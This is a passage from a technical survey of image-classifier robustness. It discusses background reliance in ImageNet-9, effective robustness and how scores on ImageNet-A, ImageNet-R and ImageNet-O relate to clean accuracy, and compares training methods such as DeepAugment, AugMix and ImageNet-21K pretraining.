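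In the other two versions, the black rectangle or repeated strip also shows roughly how large the object was, and size differs between classes. To measure how much this helps a classifier, the researchers tested a network on pictures without objects after training it on Only-FG, where it had never seen a natural background. It scored about 23%, twice the chance level. A network trained on Mixed-Rand, where backgrounds are useless for predicting the class, scored about 15%. Size therefore explains some of the success of networks trained on backgrounds, but most of their accuracy above chance must come from the scene.

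An ordinary network could ignore this information, but the ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs of the nine classes uses it, since it got 43.6% of the Only-BG-T pictures right without any training on pictures of that kind.

The same experiments are relevant to the dispute about texture and shape. When a ResNet-50 was given four times as much training data, its accuracy on silhouettes (No-FG) rose from 42% to 56%, while its accuracy on black rectangles (Only-BG-B) rose only from 33% to 34%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that more data may help networks learn to use an object's shape. Silhouettes leave more of the background visible than rectangles, but that was also true before the increase in data.

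### How many images need the background?

The researchers also compared a network's answers image by image. They counted an image as needing its background if the network classified the original correctly but got the object wrong on a random background. About 35% of the test images needed their background. In only 3% of images, the network got the object right on a random background but gave the original photograph the same wrong class as its background. Backgrounds in ImageNet's own photographs therefore help far more often than they hurt.

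The 35% is probably too high, because it doesn't control for the effect of cutting out the objects. This network's accuracy fell from 86.0% on the originals to 73.8% on Mixed-Same and 53.6% on Mixed-Rand. About 12 of the 32 points were therefore lost on Mixed-Same, where the backgrounds come from the correct class. Some of those 12 may be due to losing useful details of the original scene, but rough edges could explain many of them. The network was also weak, trained on only 5,045 images per class. The ResNet-50 trained on IN-9L lost about 21 points from the originals to Mixed-Rand, so the same count should be lower for it.

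### The worst background for each object

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. They round this figure to 88% in the abstract of the later conference version.

The 87.5% is the share of objects that the classifier gets wrong on at least one of the many backgrounds tried with each object. On Mixed-Rand, where each object gets a single random background, the ResNet-50 trained on nine classes gets only about 24% wrong.

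A search like this can produce a high number even for a network that rarely fails. The test set has 3,600 backgrounds from the eight classes an object doesn't belong to. Suppose a network gave the wrong answer on just one in a thousand of them, independently each time. The probability of at least one failure for a given object would be

$$1 - 0.999^{3600} \approx 97\%$$

The real failures are clearly not independent, since the network fails much more often than that and yet classifies one object in eight correctly on every background. Some objects are easy to recognise anywhere, and some backgrounds are unusually misleading. With the most misleading insect background, a ResNet-50 classified 52% of the objects from other classes as insects. Including the hundreds of other insect backgrounds raised the share misclassified this way at least once to only 67%.

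The worst case matters if somebody can choose the background to cause a mistake, or if even a rare mistake would be very serious. The BG-gap is a better guide to what happens when objects appear against unrelated backgrounds by chance.

### Why is the gap smaller after training on ImageNet?

The networks trained on all of ImageNet had smaller gaps than those trained on the nine classes, and Xiao and colleagues couldn't find out why.

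Finer classes might force a network to look at the object, since a meadow may help to tell dogs from fish but doesn't help much to tell one breed of dog from another. The test of this idea used 16 original classes for each broad class, 144 in total. Networks were trained on the same pictures with 9, 18, 36, 72 or 144 labels. The network with 144 labels had a gap of 13.3 points, only 2.3 less than the network with nine, and was less accurate on the original photographs.

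The other possible explanation was that ImageNet has more images. The researchers trained networks on subsets of different sizes, the largest 16 times as big as the smallest. Accuracy rose with more data, but the gap stayed about the same.

Another of their results makes the second conclusion less certain. A ResNet-50 had a gap of 20.2 points when trained on the smaller ImageNet-9 training set and 14.3 when trained on IN-9L. Xiao and colleagues call this decrease slight, although it is more than a quarter. The experiment with subsets used a lower learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each step of training, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that ImageNet's other 630 classes may play a part. Of the methods they tried, only training on Mixed-Rand reduced the gap to well below that of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

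The ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has the smaller gap mainly because it does almost eight points worse on Mixed-Same. On random backgrounds, the two ResNet-50s recognise almost the same share of objects (76.3% and 75.6%). Perhaps the one trained on ImageNet depends less on backgrounds but suffers more from the rough edges of pasted objects, and the two effects cancel out on Mixed-Rand. In that case the smaller gap does reflect less dependence on backgrounds, but the network is still no better at recognising objects pasted into unrelated scenes.

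The number of answers a network can give may also affect its score. A network trained on nine classes has to choose one of them, while a network trained on ImageNet can name things that belong to none of the nine. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) showed networks trained on ImageNet scenes without their main object, and some of the answers described the scene itself, such as "seashore" for a coast. If answers like these counted as errors on ImageNet-9, they would lower a network's score on background-only pictures even if it had used the background.

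### Pasted pictures and broad classes

Pasted objects often look wrong. The light may come from two directions, a car may be smaller than the flower behind it, and the repeated strips in the background can form visible stripes. Mixed-Same corrects for these problems only if they lower accuracy equally in both versions. They may not, since an insect's size will tend to be more plausible for another insect's background than for a vehicle's.

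The broad classes also limit what the BG-gap measures. "Bird" includes both ostriches and ducks, so Mixed-Same may put an ostrich on a lake, which counts as a background of the correct class even though it is an unusual place for an ostrich. The BG-gap therefore measures how much a network depends on links between scenes and broad groups of animals or objects, and it can miss narrower links, such as one between ostriches and dry grassland.

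Later researchers tried other ways of changing the background. *ImageNet-BG* (2025) contains about 434,000 pictures, some unaltered and others with the object moved to a new background. People rated the pictures' quality from "bad" to "very good", so a tester can leave out the least convincing ones. The new backgrounds include real scenes, textures, plain black and white, and random noise. *ImageNet-BG* reports that even recent networks often lost significant accuracy. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern CNN, was the most robust, with a drop of up to 6.4% on real backgrounds.

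*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* (2022) avoided pasting by adding random noise to either the object or the background and comparing the effects. Noise on the object did more harm on average, but for some pictures, noise on the background harmed highly accurate networks much more. These results support the finding that networks depend on backgrounds, and they avoid the main weakness of ImageNet-9. Noise is as artificial as a rough edge, but it doesn't introduce a new scene that suggests a different class.

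### Is it a mistake to use the background?

Whether a classifier should use the background depends on how clearly it can see the object. Suppose it must decide between "dog" and "bird", and that both are equally common. If the appearance of the object $o$ and the background $b$ are independent within each class, the correct odds are

$$\frac{P(\text{dog} \mid o, b)}{P(\text{bird} \mid o, b)} = \frac{P(o \mid \text{dog})}{P(o \mid \text{bird})} \times \frac{P(b \mid \text{dog})}{P(b \mid \text{bird})}$$

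Suppose a background of open sky is 50 times as common in photographs of birds as in photographs of dogs. A sharp picture of a dog leaping for a frisbee might look 1,000 times more like a dog than a bird. The odds are then 1,000/50, or 20 to 1 for "dog", so the sky doesn't change the answer. If the object is a distant dark shape that looks only ten times more like a dog than a bird, the odds are 5 to 1 for "bird". Ignoring the sky would then be a mistake, because most such shapes in the sky are birds.

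A classifier that weighed the evidence perfectly for ImageNet's photographs would therefore still have a BG-gap, because it would treat the background as informative even on Mixed-Rand, where the background contains no information about the class. The gap measures how much accuracy a network loses when the usual link between objects and scenes no longer holds, but not whether the network was wrong to use that link.

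Xiao and colleagues similarly call reliance on backgrounds a nuanced question, but they argue that networks seem to depend on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures. This is plausible, but they didn't test people on the edited images. People might also make mistakes if they saw a small, badly cut-out lizard on a striped background for a fraction of a second.

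Whether relying on the background is a fault also depends on how people use the classifier. In holiday photographs, objects mostly appear in their usual scenes, so a classifier that ignored the background would lose some accuracy. A system that has to detect a dog on a motorway can't rely on the background, because dogs are rarely there and missing one could be dangerous. For that system, accuracy on Mixed-Rand is more informative than accuracy on ordinary photographs.

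### How far can a background differ in meaning?

ImageNet-9 treats a background as either matching the object's class or not, even though a dog seems less out of place in a wolf's surroundings than in an orchestra pit. Bersch and colleagues tested whether recognition gets worse as the object and the background become less related.

They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs with software that paints over the gap. Xiao and colleagues had avoided such software, but here people guided it, reran it when necessary and rejected unconvincing results. Combining 260 of these empty scenes with objects from 918 ImageNet classes produced almost 954,000 new pictures.

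They measured how related two classes are with the help of ten ImageNet classifiers. The final layer of a classifier has a list of weights $u_i$ for each class $i$, which it uses to turn the features of an image into a score. Classes with similar weights respond to similar features. The distance between classes $i$ and $j$ is

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert\, \lVert u_j \rVert}$$

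The researchers put the ten sets of distances on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked the classes for each empty scene by their distance from the object it originally contained. If that object was a hen, for example, other birds rank among the nearest.

Bersch and colleagues tested 35 models, including CNNs, vision Transformers and a CLIP model. Accuracy declined steadily for all of them as the backgrounds grew more distant, with no sudden failure at any point. It fell by 9 to 19 percentage points between the 25 nearest classes and the 25 furthest, averaging 14.5. The models still kept most of their accuracy on pasted objects with even the most distant backgrounds.

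They also checked whether flaws in the pictures could explain the decline. Objects at large distances were not noticeably smaller or closer to the edge, and accounting for visible borders around the objects made almost no difference. Some of the decline came from the objects themselves, because objects that are hard to recognise anywhere appeared more often at large distances. After correcting for this and for differences in placement, size and background, the researchers found an average decline of 9.9 points.

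In 76 of the 260 scenes, accuracy instead tended to rise with distance. These were more often places shaped by people, while most of the scenes with a strong decline were natural. Bersch and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a natural scene may create stronger expectations, whereas many different things could plausibly appear in a room or a street.

A more serious problem is that the result depends on how one measures distance. Using classifiers to measure it seems circular, especially since eight of the ten were also among the models tested. But the decline was almost as large (13.3 points) for models from unrelated families. Averaging the distances from three networks that had learned their features without labels, with only a final layer trained on ImageNet's classes, also gave a decline of 12.0 points.

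When the researchers instead compared example photographs of the classes directly, accuracy fell and then rose, ending about two points higher than it began. Distances in WordNet, which come closest to the ordinary idea of difference in meaning, also produced a U-shaped curve. The steady decline in the paper's title therefore applies to distance as classifiers learn it from ImageNet's labels. It doesn't show that a background harms accuracy more when people see it as less related to the object.

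Bersch and colleagues also examined the internal causes of errors in a vision Transformer, ViT-B/16. They estimated the class indicated by each of a picture's 196 patches in the last layers. In some errors, many patches indicated the correct object, but the network chose a different class. The correct class was among its top five in 98.7% of these cases.

They then wrote a rule that replaced the network's answer with its second choice, mainly when the two scores were close and the patches supporting the second choice formed a tighter cluster. In a sample of 75,000 pictures, the rule corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 percentage points, though the researchers had tuned the rule on the same pictures. Most of the decline with distance came from a different kind of error, in which hardly any patches pointed to the object.

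## How the scores follow accuracy on the standard validation set

A classifier that does well on the standard validation set tends to do well on other pictures too. ResNet-152 makes fewer errors than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-R, but it also makes fewer on the standard validation set, so its better score on ImageNet-R may come from higher accuracy overall rather than any particular skill with the drawings and toys in that test set.

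Ignoring accuracy on the standard validation set can make unrelated abilities look connected. Gu and colleagues found in 2019 that classifiers that coped well with changes in colour also coped well with small changes between video frames, with correlations near 0.95. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues pointed out that accurate classifiers tend to be better at both. When they controlled for standard accuracy, the correlations were only 0.1 to 0.5. They had also checked their video frames more carefully, which may explain part of the difference.

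### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions, most of them artificial changes such as blur or noise. They included ImageNet-A and, in an appendix, ImageNet-R, but not ImageNet-O or ImageNet-9. They call 78 of the classifiers standard, meaning that they learned from ImageNet-1K alone, without any special effort to make them robust. Another 86 used a method meant to improve robustness, and 30 had much more training data. (These counts leave out ten of the 204.)

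For each shifted test set, the researchers plotted accuracy on that set against clean accuracy and fitted a line to the standard models. The line gives a baseline $\beta(x)$, the accuracy to expect on the shifted set from a standard model with clean accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above the line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is clean accuracy and $\text{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted set.

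The researchers first converted the accuracies to a logit scale, because this gave the best straight-line fits:

$$\text{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} \qquad\qquad \text{logit}(\beta(x)) = m \cdot \text{logit}(x) + c$$

The fraction $a/(1-a)$ is the odds of a correct answer, and the fit determines $m$ and $c$. Increasing accuracy from 50% to 55% raises the odds from 1 to about 1.2, while increasing it from 90% to 95% raises them from 9 to 19. The second increase is almost four times as large on the logit scale, so the same gain in percentage points counts for more when few errors remain.

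In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A has an accuracy of 80% on the clean set and 75% on the shifted set, and model B has 90% and 76%. The example has no baseline, so suppose the shift halves a standard model's odds of being right ($m = 1$ and $c = -\ln 2$). A standard model with 80% clean accuracy would see its odds fall from 4 to 2, which is an accuracy of 66.7%, and one with 90% would see them fall from 9 to 4.5, or 81.8%.

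| | Clean accuracy (%) | Shifted accuracy (%) | Baseline (%) | Effective robustness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 75 | 66.7 | +8.3 |
| Model B | 90 | 76 | 81.8 | −5.8 |

Model A has higher effective robustness, but model B is still the better choice for anyone who only wants the shifted pictures labelled correctly. Effective robustness is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a new method did more than raise clean accuracy.

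It can also make a harmful method look good. Suppose that model A is model B after some additional training that was meant to make it robust. The training has moved the model from below the line to well above it, but the model now gets fewer shifted pictures right. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, which compares the changed model $f'$ with the original $f$:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

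In the example, $\tau$ is −1 point. A useful method should make both $\rho$ and $\tau$ positive. On one set of video frames, ResNet-50s trained to resist adversarial examples had an average $\rho$ of 4.3 points but an average $\tau$ of −8.5.

### How far to trust the line

The line fits best on ImageNetV2, an attempt to recreate the validation set by repeating the original procedure. Clean accuracy explains nearly all the variation in standard models' ImageNetV2 scores ($r^2 = 1.00$). Among models more accurate than ResNet-50, the highest effective robustness was only 2.1 points.

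Training on more photographs of the same kind doesn't seem to lift a model above the line that relates ImageNetV2 accuracy to accuracy on the standard validation set. Taori and colleagues trained some networks on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet's training images, and others on as few as 125 of its classes. The networks' accuracy changed, but they stayed on that line.

The line summarizes only models that existed in 2020. The baseline comes from models trained on ImageNet-1K and may not suit models trained on other data. Taori and colleagues also warn that on other shifts the baseline might depend on more than clean accuracy, for example on architecture.

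The choice of models can make the pattern look more reliable than it is. According to *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), studies like these describe only what existing methods achieve. Researchers who keep only the models with the highest clean accuracy discard any that gave up some of that accuracy for robustness, so they can't tell whether this trade-off exists. The 204 classifiers include many robust models with low clean accuracy, so the objection applies less to this study than to studies that compare only the leading models.

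### ImageNet-R: a rough line

Standard models' ImageNet-R scores also rise roughly linearly with clean accuracy, so clean accuracy gives a reasonable first estimate of the score. The best model without extra training data, an EfficientNet trained with AdvProp, got 57.8%. Its effective robustness was 7.5 points, so a standard model with the same clean accuracy would get about 50.3%.

Its lead over the ResNet-50 that scored 36.1% is 22 points. If that ResNet-50 is on the line, about 14 of those points come from being a better classifier in general, and only the other 7.5 need further explanation.

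Accuracy on the standard validation set predicts accuracy on ImageNet-R much less well than it predicts accuracy on ImageNetV2. Some models trained on extra data scored up to 29.1 points higher than their validation accuracy predicted, while others scored as predicted or lower. Perhaps this is because networks with the same validation accuracy can rely on different cues, some of which are missing from drawings.

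### ImageNet-A: a bend at the ResNet-50

In the next table, the clean accuracies on all 1,000 classes come from Taori and colleagues, and the ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues. The two groups may not have used identical copies of each network, so small differences mean little. DPN-68 is a CNN of a different design from the ResNets.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O AUPR (%) |
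|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 1.8 | 15.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 1.2 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3 | 1.9 | 16.0 |
| DPN-68 | 75.9 | 3.5 | 17.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 2.2 | 16.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4 | 4.7 | 17.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 6.1 | 18.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 79.3 | 10.2 | 20.5 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, accuracy on the standard validation set rises by almost 20 points, but the ImageNet-A score rises by only 0.4. From ResNet-50 to ResNeXt-101, the gains are 3.2 points on the standard validation set and 8 on ImageNet-A.

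Taori and colleagues found the same change in slope in their larger collection of models. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by at least eight percentage points for each extra point on ImageNet.

The table shows a gain of only about 2.5 points on ImageNet-A for each point of clean accuracy, probably because it measures clean accuracy on all 1,000 classes. Taori and colleagues used only ImageNet-A's 200 classes, where networks make fewer errors and differ less from one another. ResNeXt-101 makes 13% fewer errors than ResNet-50 on the full 1,000 classes. If it also makes 13% fewer errors on the 200 classes, and ResNet-50 gets 8% of those photographs wrong, then ResNeXt-101 gains only about one point of clean accuracy there, compared with eight points on ImageNet-A.

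The bend follows from how Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the pictures. Imagine that all networks find the same pictures hard, so that a network with accuracy $x$ on the unfiltered collection gets exactly the easiest share $x$ right. The filter removes the share $x_0$ that ResNet-50 gets right. A weaker network could only have recognised pictures that are now gone, so it scores zero. A stronger network also recognises some of the remaining pictures:

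$$\text{acc}_A(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \leq x_0 \\[4pt] \dfrac{x - x_0}{1 - x_0} & \text{if } x > x_0 \end{cases}$$

Above the bend, each extra point of accuracy on the unfiltered collection adds $1/(1 - x_0)$ points on the filtered one. About 11% of the dragonfly photographs remained after the ResNet-50 filter, so $1 - x_0$ is about 0.11 and each extra point adds about nine. This is close to the observed figure of eight, but partly by luck, because Taori and colleagues measured clean accuracy on ImageNet's photographs rather than on the unfiltered collection.

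Pictures that are hard for one real network are largely hard for others too, but the overlap isn't perfect, which is why the weaker networks score 1% to 3% instead of zero. If AlexNet's errors were unrelated to ResNet-50's, the filter would have removed pictures that are easy for AlexNet and pictures that are hard for it alike, and AlexNet would have scored far above 1.8%.

Clean accuracy therefore hardly predicts ImageNet-A scores below the bend, but predicts them much better above it. Models with similar clean accuracy can still score differently. ResNet-152 and a ResNet-101 with an extra component called Squeeze-and-Excitation have almost the same clean accuracy (78.3% and 78.4%), but score 6.1% and 8.6% on ImageNet-A.

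The bend also explains why ImageNet-A's low scores at release didn't mean that progress would be slow. A score of 2% meant that a network was no better than the one used for filtering, but a network didn't have to be much better to score far higher. By 2026, the best classifier in Guo's study matched the label on 91.5% of a sample. On test sets without such filtering, such as ImageNetV2, accuracy fell less at first, but later models closed the gap more slowly.

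Something similar had already happened with SWAG, an adversarially filtered test of common-sense reasoning about text. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, BERT scored 86%. Taori and colleagues conclude that adversarial filtering can produce tests that are hard only for a particular generation of models. This also limits the finding that other networks misclassify ImageNet-A's pictures. Networks no more accurate than about ResNet-50's level do so reliably, but the error rate falls as networks improve beyond that.

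### ImageNet-9: higher scores and uneven gaps

Xiao and colleagues plotted scores on the ImageNet-9 versions against clean accuracy for networks trained on ImageNet. Networks with higher clean accuracy tended to score higher on every version, including the pictures that show only a background. The table gives the results for five of these networks, ordered by clean accuracy on all 1,000 classes.

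| Clean accuracy (%) | Mixed-Same (%) | Mixed-Rand (%) | BG-gap (points) | Only-BG-T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.9 (MobileNet) | 69.7 | 56.1 | 13.6 | 15.7 |
| 77.2 (EfficientNet-B0) | 79.7 | 67.8 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 77.6 (ResNet-50) | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 | 17.8 |
| 78.5 (Wide ResNet) | 81.7 | 73.0 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| 80.0 | 85.4 | 77.6 | 7.8 | 20.6 |

From the weakest network to the strongest, accuracy rises by 5 points on backgrounds alone and by 21.5 points on objects in front of random backgrounds. Better networks are better at using the background, but their ability to recognise the object improves much faster, which Xiao and colleagues find promising. They suggest that accuracy on background-only pictures may rise because networks need backgrounds to reach their high accuracies, or because something about their design or training favours background features even when they aren't needed.

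The BG-gap generally narrows as accuracy rises, but not steadily. EfficientNet-B0 and ResNet-50 differ by only 0.4 points in clean accuracy, yet EfficientNet-B0 has twice the gap. Both networks that are more accurate than ResNet-50 also have larger gaps. With 4,050 pictures in each version, chance could shift a gap by nearly two points. The difference between 7.8 and 8.7 therefore means little, but the difference between 11.9 and 6.0 is too large to be due to chance.

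EfficientNet-B0 has the lowest accuracy on backgrounds alone, at about the level of random guessing, but the second-largest BG-gap. Apparently, a network can lose a lot of accuracy when the background changes even if it can't identify the class from the background alone.

Part of the narrowing also comes from measuring the gap in percentage points, because the gap has to shrink as accuracy on both versions approaches 100%. Comparing the odds of a correct answer avoids this problem. For MobileNet, the odds are 1.80 times as high on Mixed-Same as on Mixed-Rand, and for the strongest network, 1.69 times. If the ratio had stayed at 1.80, the strongest network's gap would be 8.9 points instead of 7.8, so higher accuracy alone could explain nearly 5 of the 6 points by which the gap shrinks. By this measure, only ResNet-50 stands out, with a ratio of 1.44.

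Clean accuracy is therefore a better predictor of how well a network recognises objects on unfamiliar backgrounds than of how much it depends on the background. Five networks, all trained on ImageNet, are too few to support many further conclusions.

### ImageNet-O and the detection of unknown classes

Hendrycks and colleagues note that scores improve more slowly on ImageNet-O than on ImageNet-A. Their best network, DeiT-base, scored 26 points higher than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A but only 8.6 points higher on ImageNet-O, though the two metrics aren't directly comparable.

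Among similar networks, higher clean accuracy seems to go with a higher ImageNet-O score. The five ResNets in the earlier table are in the same order on ImageNet-O as on the validation set, with a correlation of 0.92. This pattern does not always hold across different designs. DPN-68 has slightly lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 but a higher ImageNet-O score than ResNet-101.

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found much the same pattern with other unknown classes. They first trained a small network on some of the classes in several simple datasets and treated the rest as unknown. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones was 0.95. They then tested larger networks on ImageNet, with 1,000 unknown classes that closely resembled the known ones and 1,000 that didn't. The correlations were 0.88 for the similar classes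 and 0.63 for the others. Within the ResNet family, they were 0.99 or higher for both.

Their explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are correct:

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid f(x) = p) = p$$

With unlimited data, the usual training method would produce perfectly calibrated networks. Vaze and colleagues therefore expect networks that make fewer errors to be better calibrated, and better-calibrated networks to be less confident about unknown objects.

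The last step of this explanation is weak because calibration in this sense concerns images of known classes. A classifier could be perfectly calibrated on those and still be 99% confident that every T. rex is a triceratops. The explanation also needs the assumption that whatever makes a network unsure about a difficult known object makes it unsure about an unknown one. ImageNet-O consists of images for which this assumption failed in a ResNet-50.

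Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, tested 525 classifiers and criticised ImageNet-O for this reason. All the other models they tested did better on it than ResNet-50. Hendrycks and colleagues had found several networks that did worse than ResNet-50, including AlexNet, but they had tested a newly trained ResNet-50. Galil and colleagues took theirs from a public collection, so it may have been the same network used to select the images.

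They instead made a separate test for each classifier. They measured its average confidence on 150 images from each of thousands of unknown classes, sorted the classes by confidence and picked groups of 1,000 classes at 11 levels of difficulty. They then tested the classifier on other images of these classes. More accurate classifiers tended to detect unknown classes better, but at the hardest level, every classifier was close to chance. Some of these classes would be difficult for most people too. Every classifier labelled more than half of the viceroy butterflies as monarchs, a species that looks almost identical.

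All these comparisons mix networks of different sizes and designs. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 56 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training on ImageNet. They averaged the results of 21 detectors on eight sets of unknown images, including NINCO but not ImageNet-O. For networks with clean accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original ResNet-50, detection improved as accuracy rose (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, detection declined very slightly as accuracy rose (correlation −0.08).

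The decline is so weak that it is better described as no relationship. Even the improvement below 76.2% comes mostly from adversarially trained networks, which have low accuracy and poor detection. The results also depend on the detector. With softmax confidence, the score Hendrycks and colleagues used for ImageNet-O, detection improved steeply up to the original ResNet-50's accuracy. Above that accuracy, some newer detectors got markedly worse while others hardly changed.

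Krumpl and colleagues suggest that some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of training images, squeeze a network's features and highest scores into a narrower range. The features and scores of known and unknown objects then overlap more, even though the network is better at telling the known classes apart.

Vaze and colleagues had reported the opposite for training methods. In their experiments, longer training and more varied images improved both accuracy and detection, but the network was small and trained on only 20 classes. Such results don't always carry over to ImageNet. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports that Outlier Exposure, the best method on standard benchmarks, performed poorly in larger tests. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the same study found a negative correlation between accuracy and detection at large scale. A larger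 ResNet will therefore probably do better on ImageNet-O, but a ResNet-50 with higher clean accuracy because of a new training method may not.

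## Why a change that helps on one test set can fail on another

A new training method can make a ResNet-50 better at labelling photographs without helping it to detect unknown classes. Similarly, training a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs helps it label the drawings and toys in ImageNet-R but not the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. Pretraining it on a larger collection of photographs mostly helps with ImageNet-A instead.

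### The results side by side

The papers that introduced the four test sets also tried out ways of improving the scores, mostly by changing one thing about a ResNet-50.

ResNet-152 has the same basic design but more layers. CBAM and Squeeze-and-Excitation (SE) are small components that use information from the whole picture to strengthen or weaken individual features. Hendrycks and colleagues count both as forms of self-attention.

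Other changes affect the training images. Style transfer repaints them in the styles of artworks. AugMix applies random combinations of simple edits, such as shifting a picture or reducing its number of colours, and blends the results. DeepAugment distorts pictures with a neural network. In adversarial training, the classifier learns from pictures with small pixel changes designed to fool it. With ImageNet-21K pretraining, it trains first on the full ImageNet, about 14 million images, and then on ImageNet-1K.

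Empty cells in the table mean that the papers give no figure. Clean error is for ImageNet-R's 200 classes, except in the last two rows, where it is for the unedited pictures of ImageNet-9. The networks in those two rows were trained only on versions of ImageNet-9, so their results are comparable only with each other.

| | Clean error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | ImageNet-A accuracy (%) | ImageNet-O AUPR (%) | BG-gap (points) |
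|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 2.2 | 16.2 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 6.8 | 58.7 | 6.1 | 18.0 | |
| ResNet-50 with CBAM | 7.0 | 63.2 | 6.9 | | |
| ResNet-50 with SE | | | 6.2 | 17.5 | |
| Style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 2.0 or 2.3 | | |
| AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 3.8 | | |
| DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 3.5 | | |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 3.9 | | |
| Adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 1.7 | | No improvement |
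| ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 11.4 | 21.9 | |
| Trained on ImageNet-9 originals | 14.1 | | | | 20.2 |
| Trained on Mixed-Rand | 26.8 | | | | −0.2 |

Style transfer has two ImageNet-A scores because two papers report different results. *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports a gain of 0.13 points over the ordinary ResNet-50, while *The Many Faces of Robustness* reports a small loss. The gain is about ten of the 7,500 photographs, so both results amount to no effect.

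Using a larger network is the only change that clearly helps on ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O alike. The evidence on whether it reduces reliance on backgrounds is mixed. The Wide ResNet had a larger BG-gap than the ResNet-50 when both were trained on ImageNet, but a slightly smaller one when both were trained on the nine classes.

### How DeepAugment works

DeepAugment uses two image-to-image networks, which take in one picture and return another. CAE compresses pictures and restores them, and EDSR increases their resolution. Normally the output looks much like the input.

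DeepAugment randomly alters these networks as they process a picture. It might reverse the sign of some parameters, set others to zero, or drop part of the signal between two layers. The output picture still shows the same object, but with distortions. Each of the two networks makes one distorted copy of every training image, and the copies keep the original's label. The classifier then trains on both the originals and the copies.

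Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the two sources separately. The error rate on ImageNet-R was 60.3% with only EDSR's copies, 58.5% with only CAE's, and 57.8% with both.

They then replaced CAE and EDSR with small networks that had random parameters and no training at all. Each picture $x$ passes through four blocks, and each block computes

$$x + \varepsilon f(x)$$

where $f$ is a random network and $\varepsilon$ is a random number between 0.375 and 0.75. Because the block adds its distortion to $x$, much of the original picture survives. This version had an error of 57.6%, about the same as with the trained networks, and combining all three sources reduced it to 56.0%. The distortions apparently don't need to come from a network that has learned anything about images. Variety seems to matter more, which would also explain why adding AugMix to DeepAugment helps so much.

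### Renditions and difficult photographs

Three of the modified ResNet-50s in the table have almost the same clean error: 7.0% with CBAM, 7.0% with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 7.1% with AugMix. Their error across all 1,000 classes combined also differs by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Clean error therefore can't explain why their scores differ so much on the shifted test sets.

AugMix has the lowest error of the three on ImageNet-R, by about four points, but also the lowest accuracy on ImageNet-A. Pretraining gives three times AugMix's accuracy on ImageNet-A, but reduces the ordinary ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R by only 1.1 points.

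The likely reason is that the two test sets differ from ImageNet in different ways. ImageNet-R includes objects with unusual surfaces, such as a plush lion, and style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment all make surfaces a less reliable cue during training. The objects in ImageNet-A's photographs have ordinary surfaces but are often small or in unusual places. Altering the surface of a large, centred fox during training doesn't prepare a network to recognise a tiny one in a cluttered landscape.

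ImageNet-21K has more photographs and many more classes, so it probably shows objects in a wider range of scenes. But the same people collected it in the same way as ImageNet-1K, so it probably contains few drawings or toys. This would explain why training on ten times as much data improves accuracy on ImageNet-R so little.

Some other ways of altering the training images raised accuracy on ImageNet-A more. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, hiding a random part of each picture (Cutout) raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 2.2% to 4.4%. Blending two pictures and their labels (Mixup) raised it to 6.6%, and pasting a piece of one picture over another (CutMix) raised it to 7.3%. Perhaps Cutout and CutMix help because the network has to recognise partly hidden objects, which CutMix also puts in unfamiliar surroundings. But the paper doesn't give these networks' clean accuracy. Above ResNet-50's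 level, small gains in clean accuracy go with large gains on ImageNet-A, so the methods may simply have produced slightly better classifiers.

Training on ImageNet-A itself didn't help. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 further on 80% of the test set, or about 30 photographs per class, and tested it on the rest. It still got less than 2% right, and its top five guesses included the correct class less than 5% of the time. The photographs evidently share no simple feature that a ResNet-50 can learn from 6,000 examples.

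### Changes to the network's design

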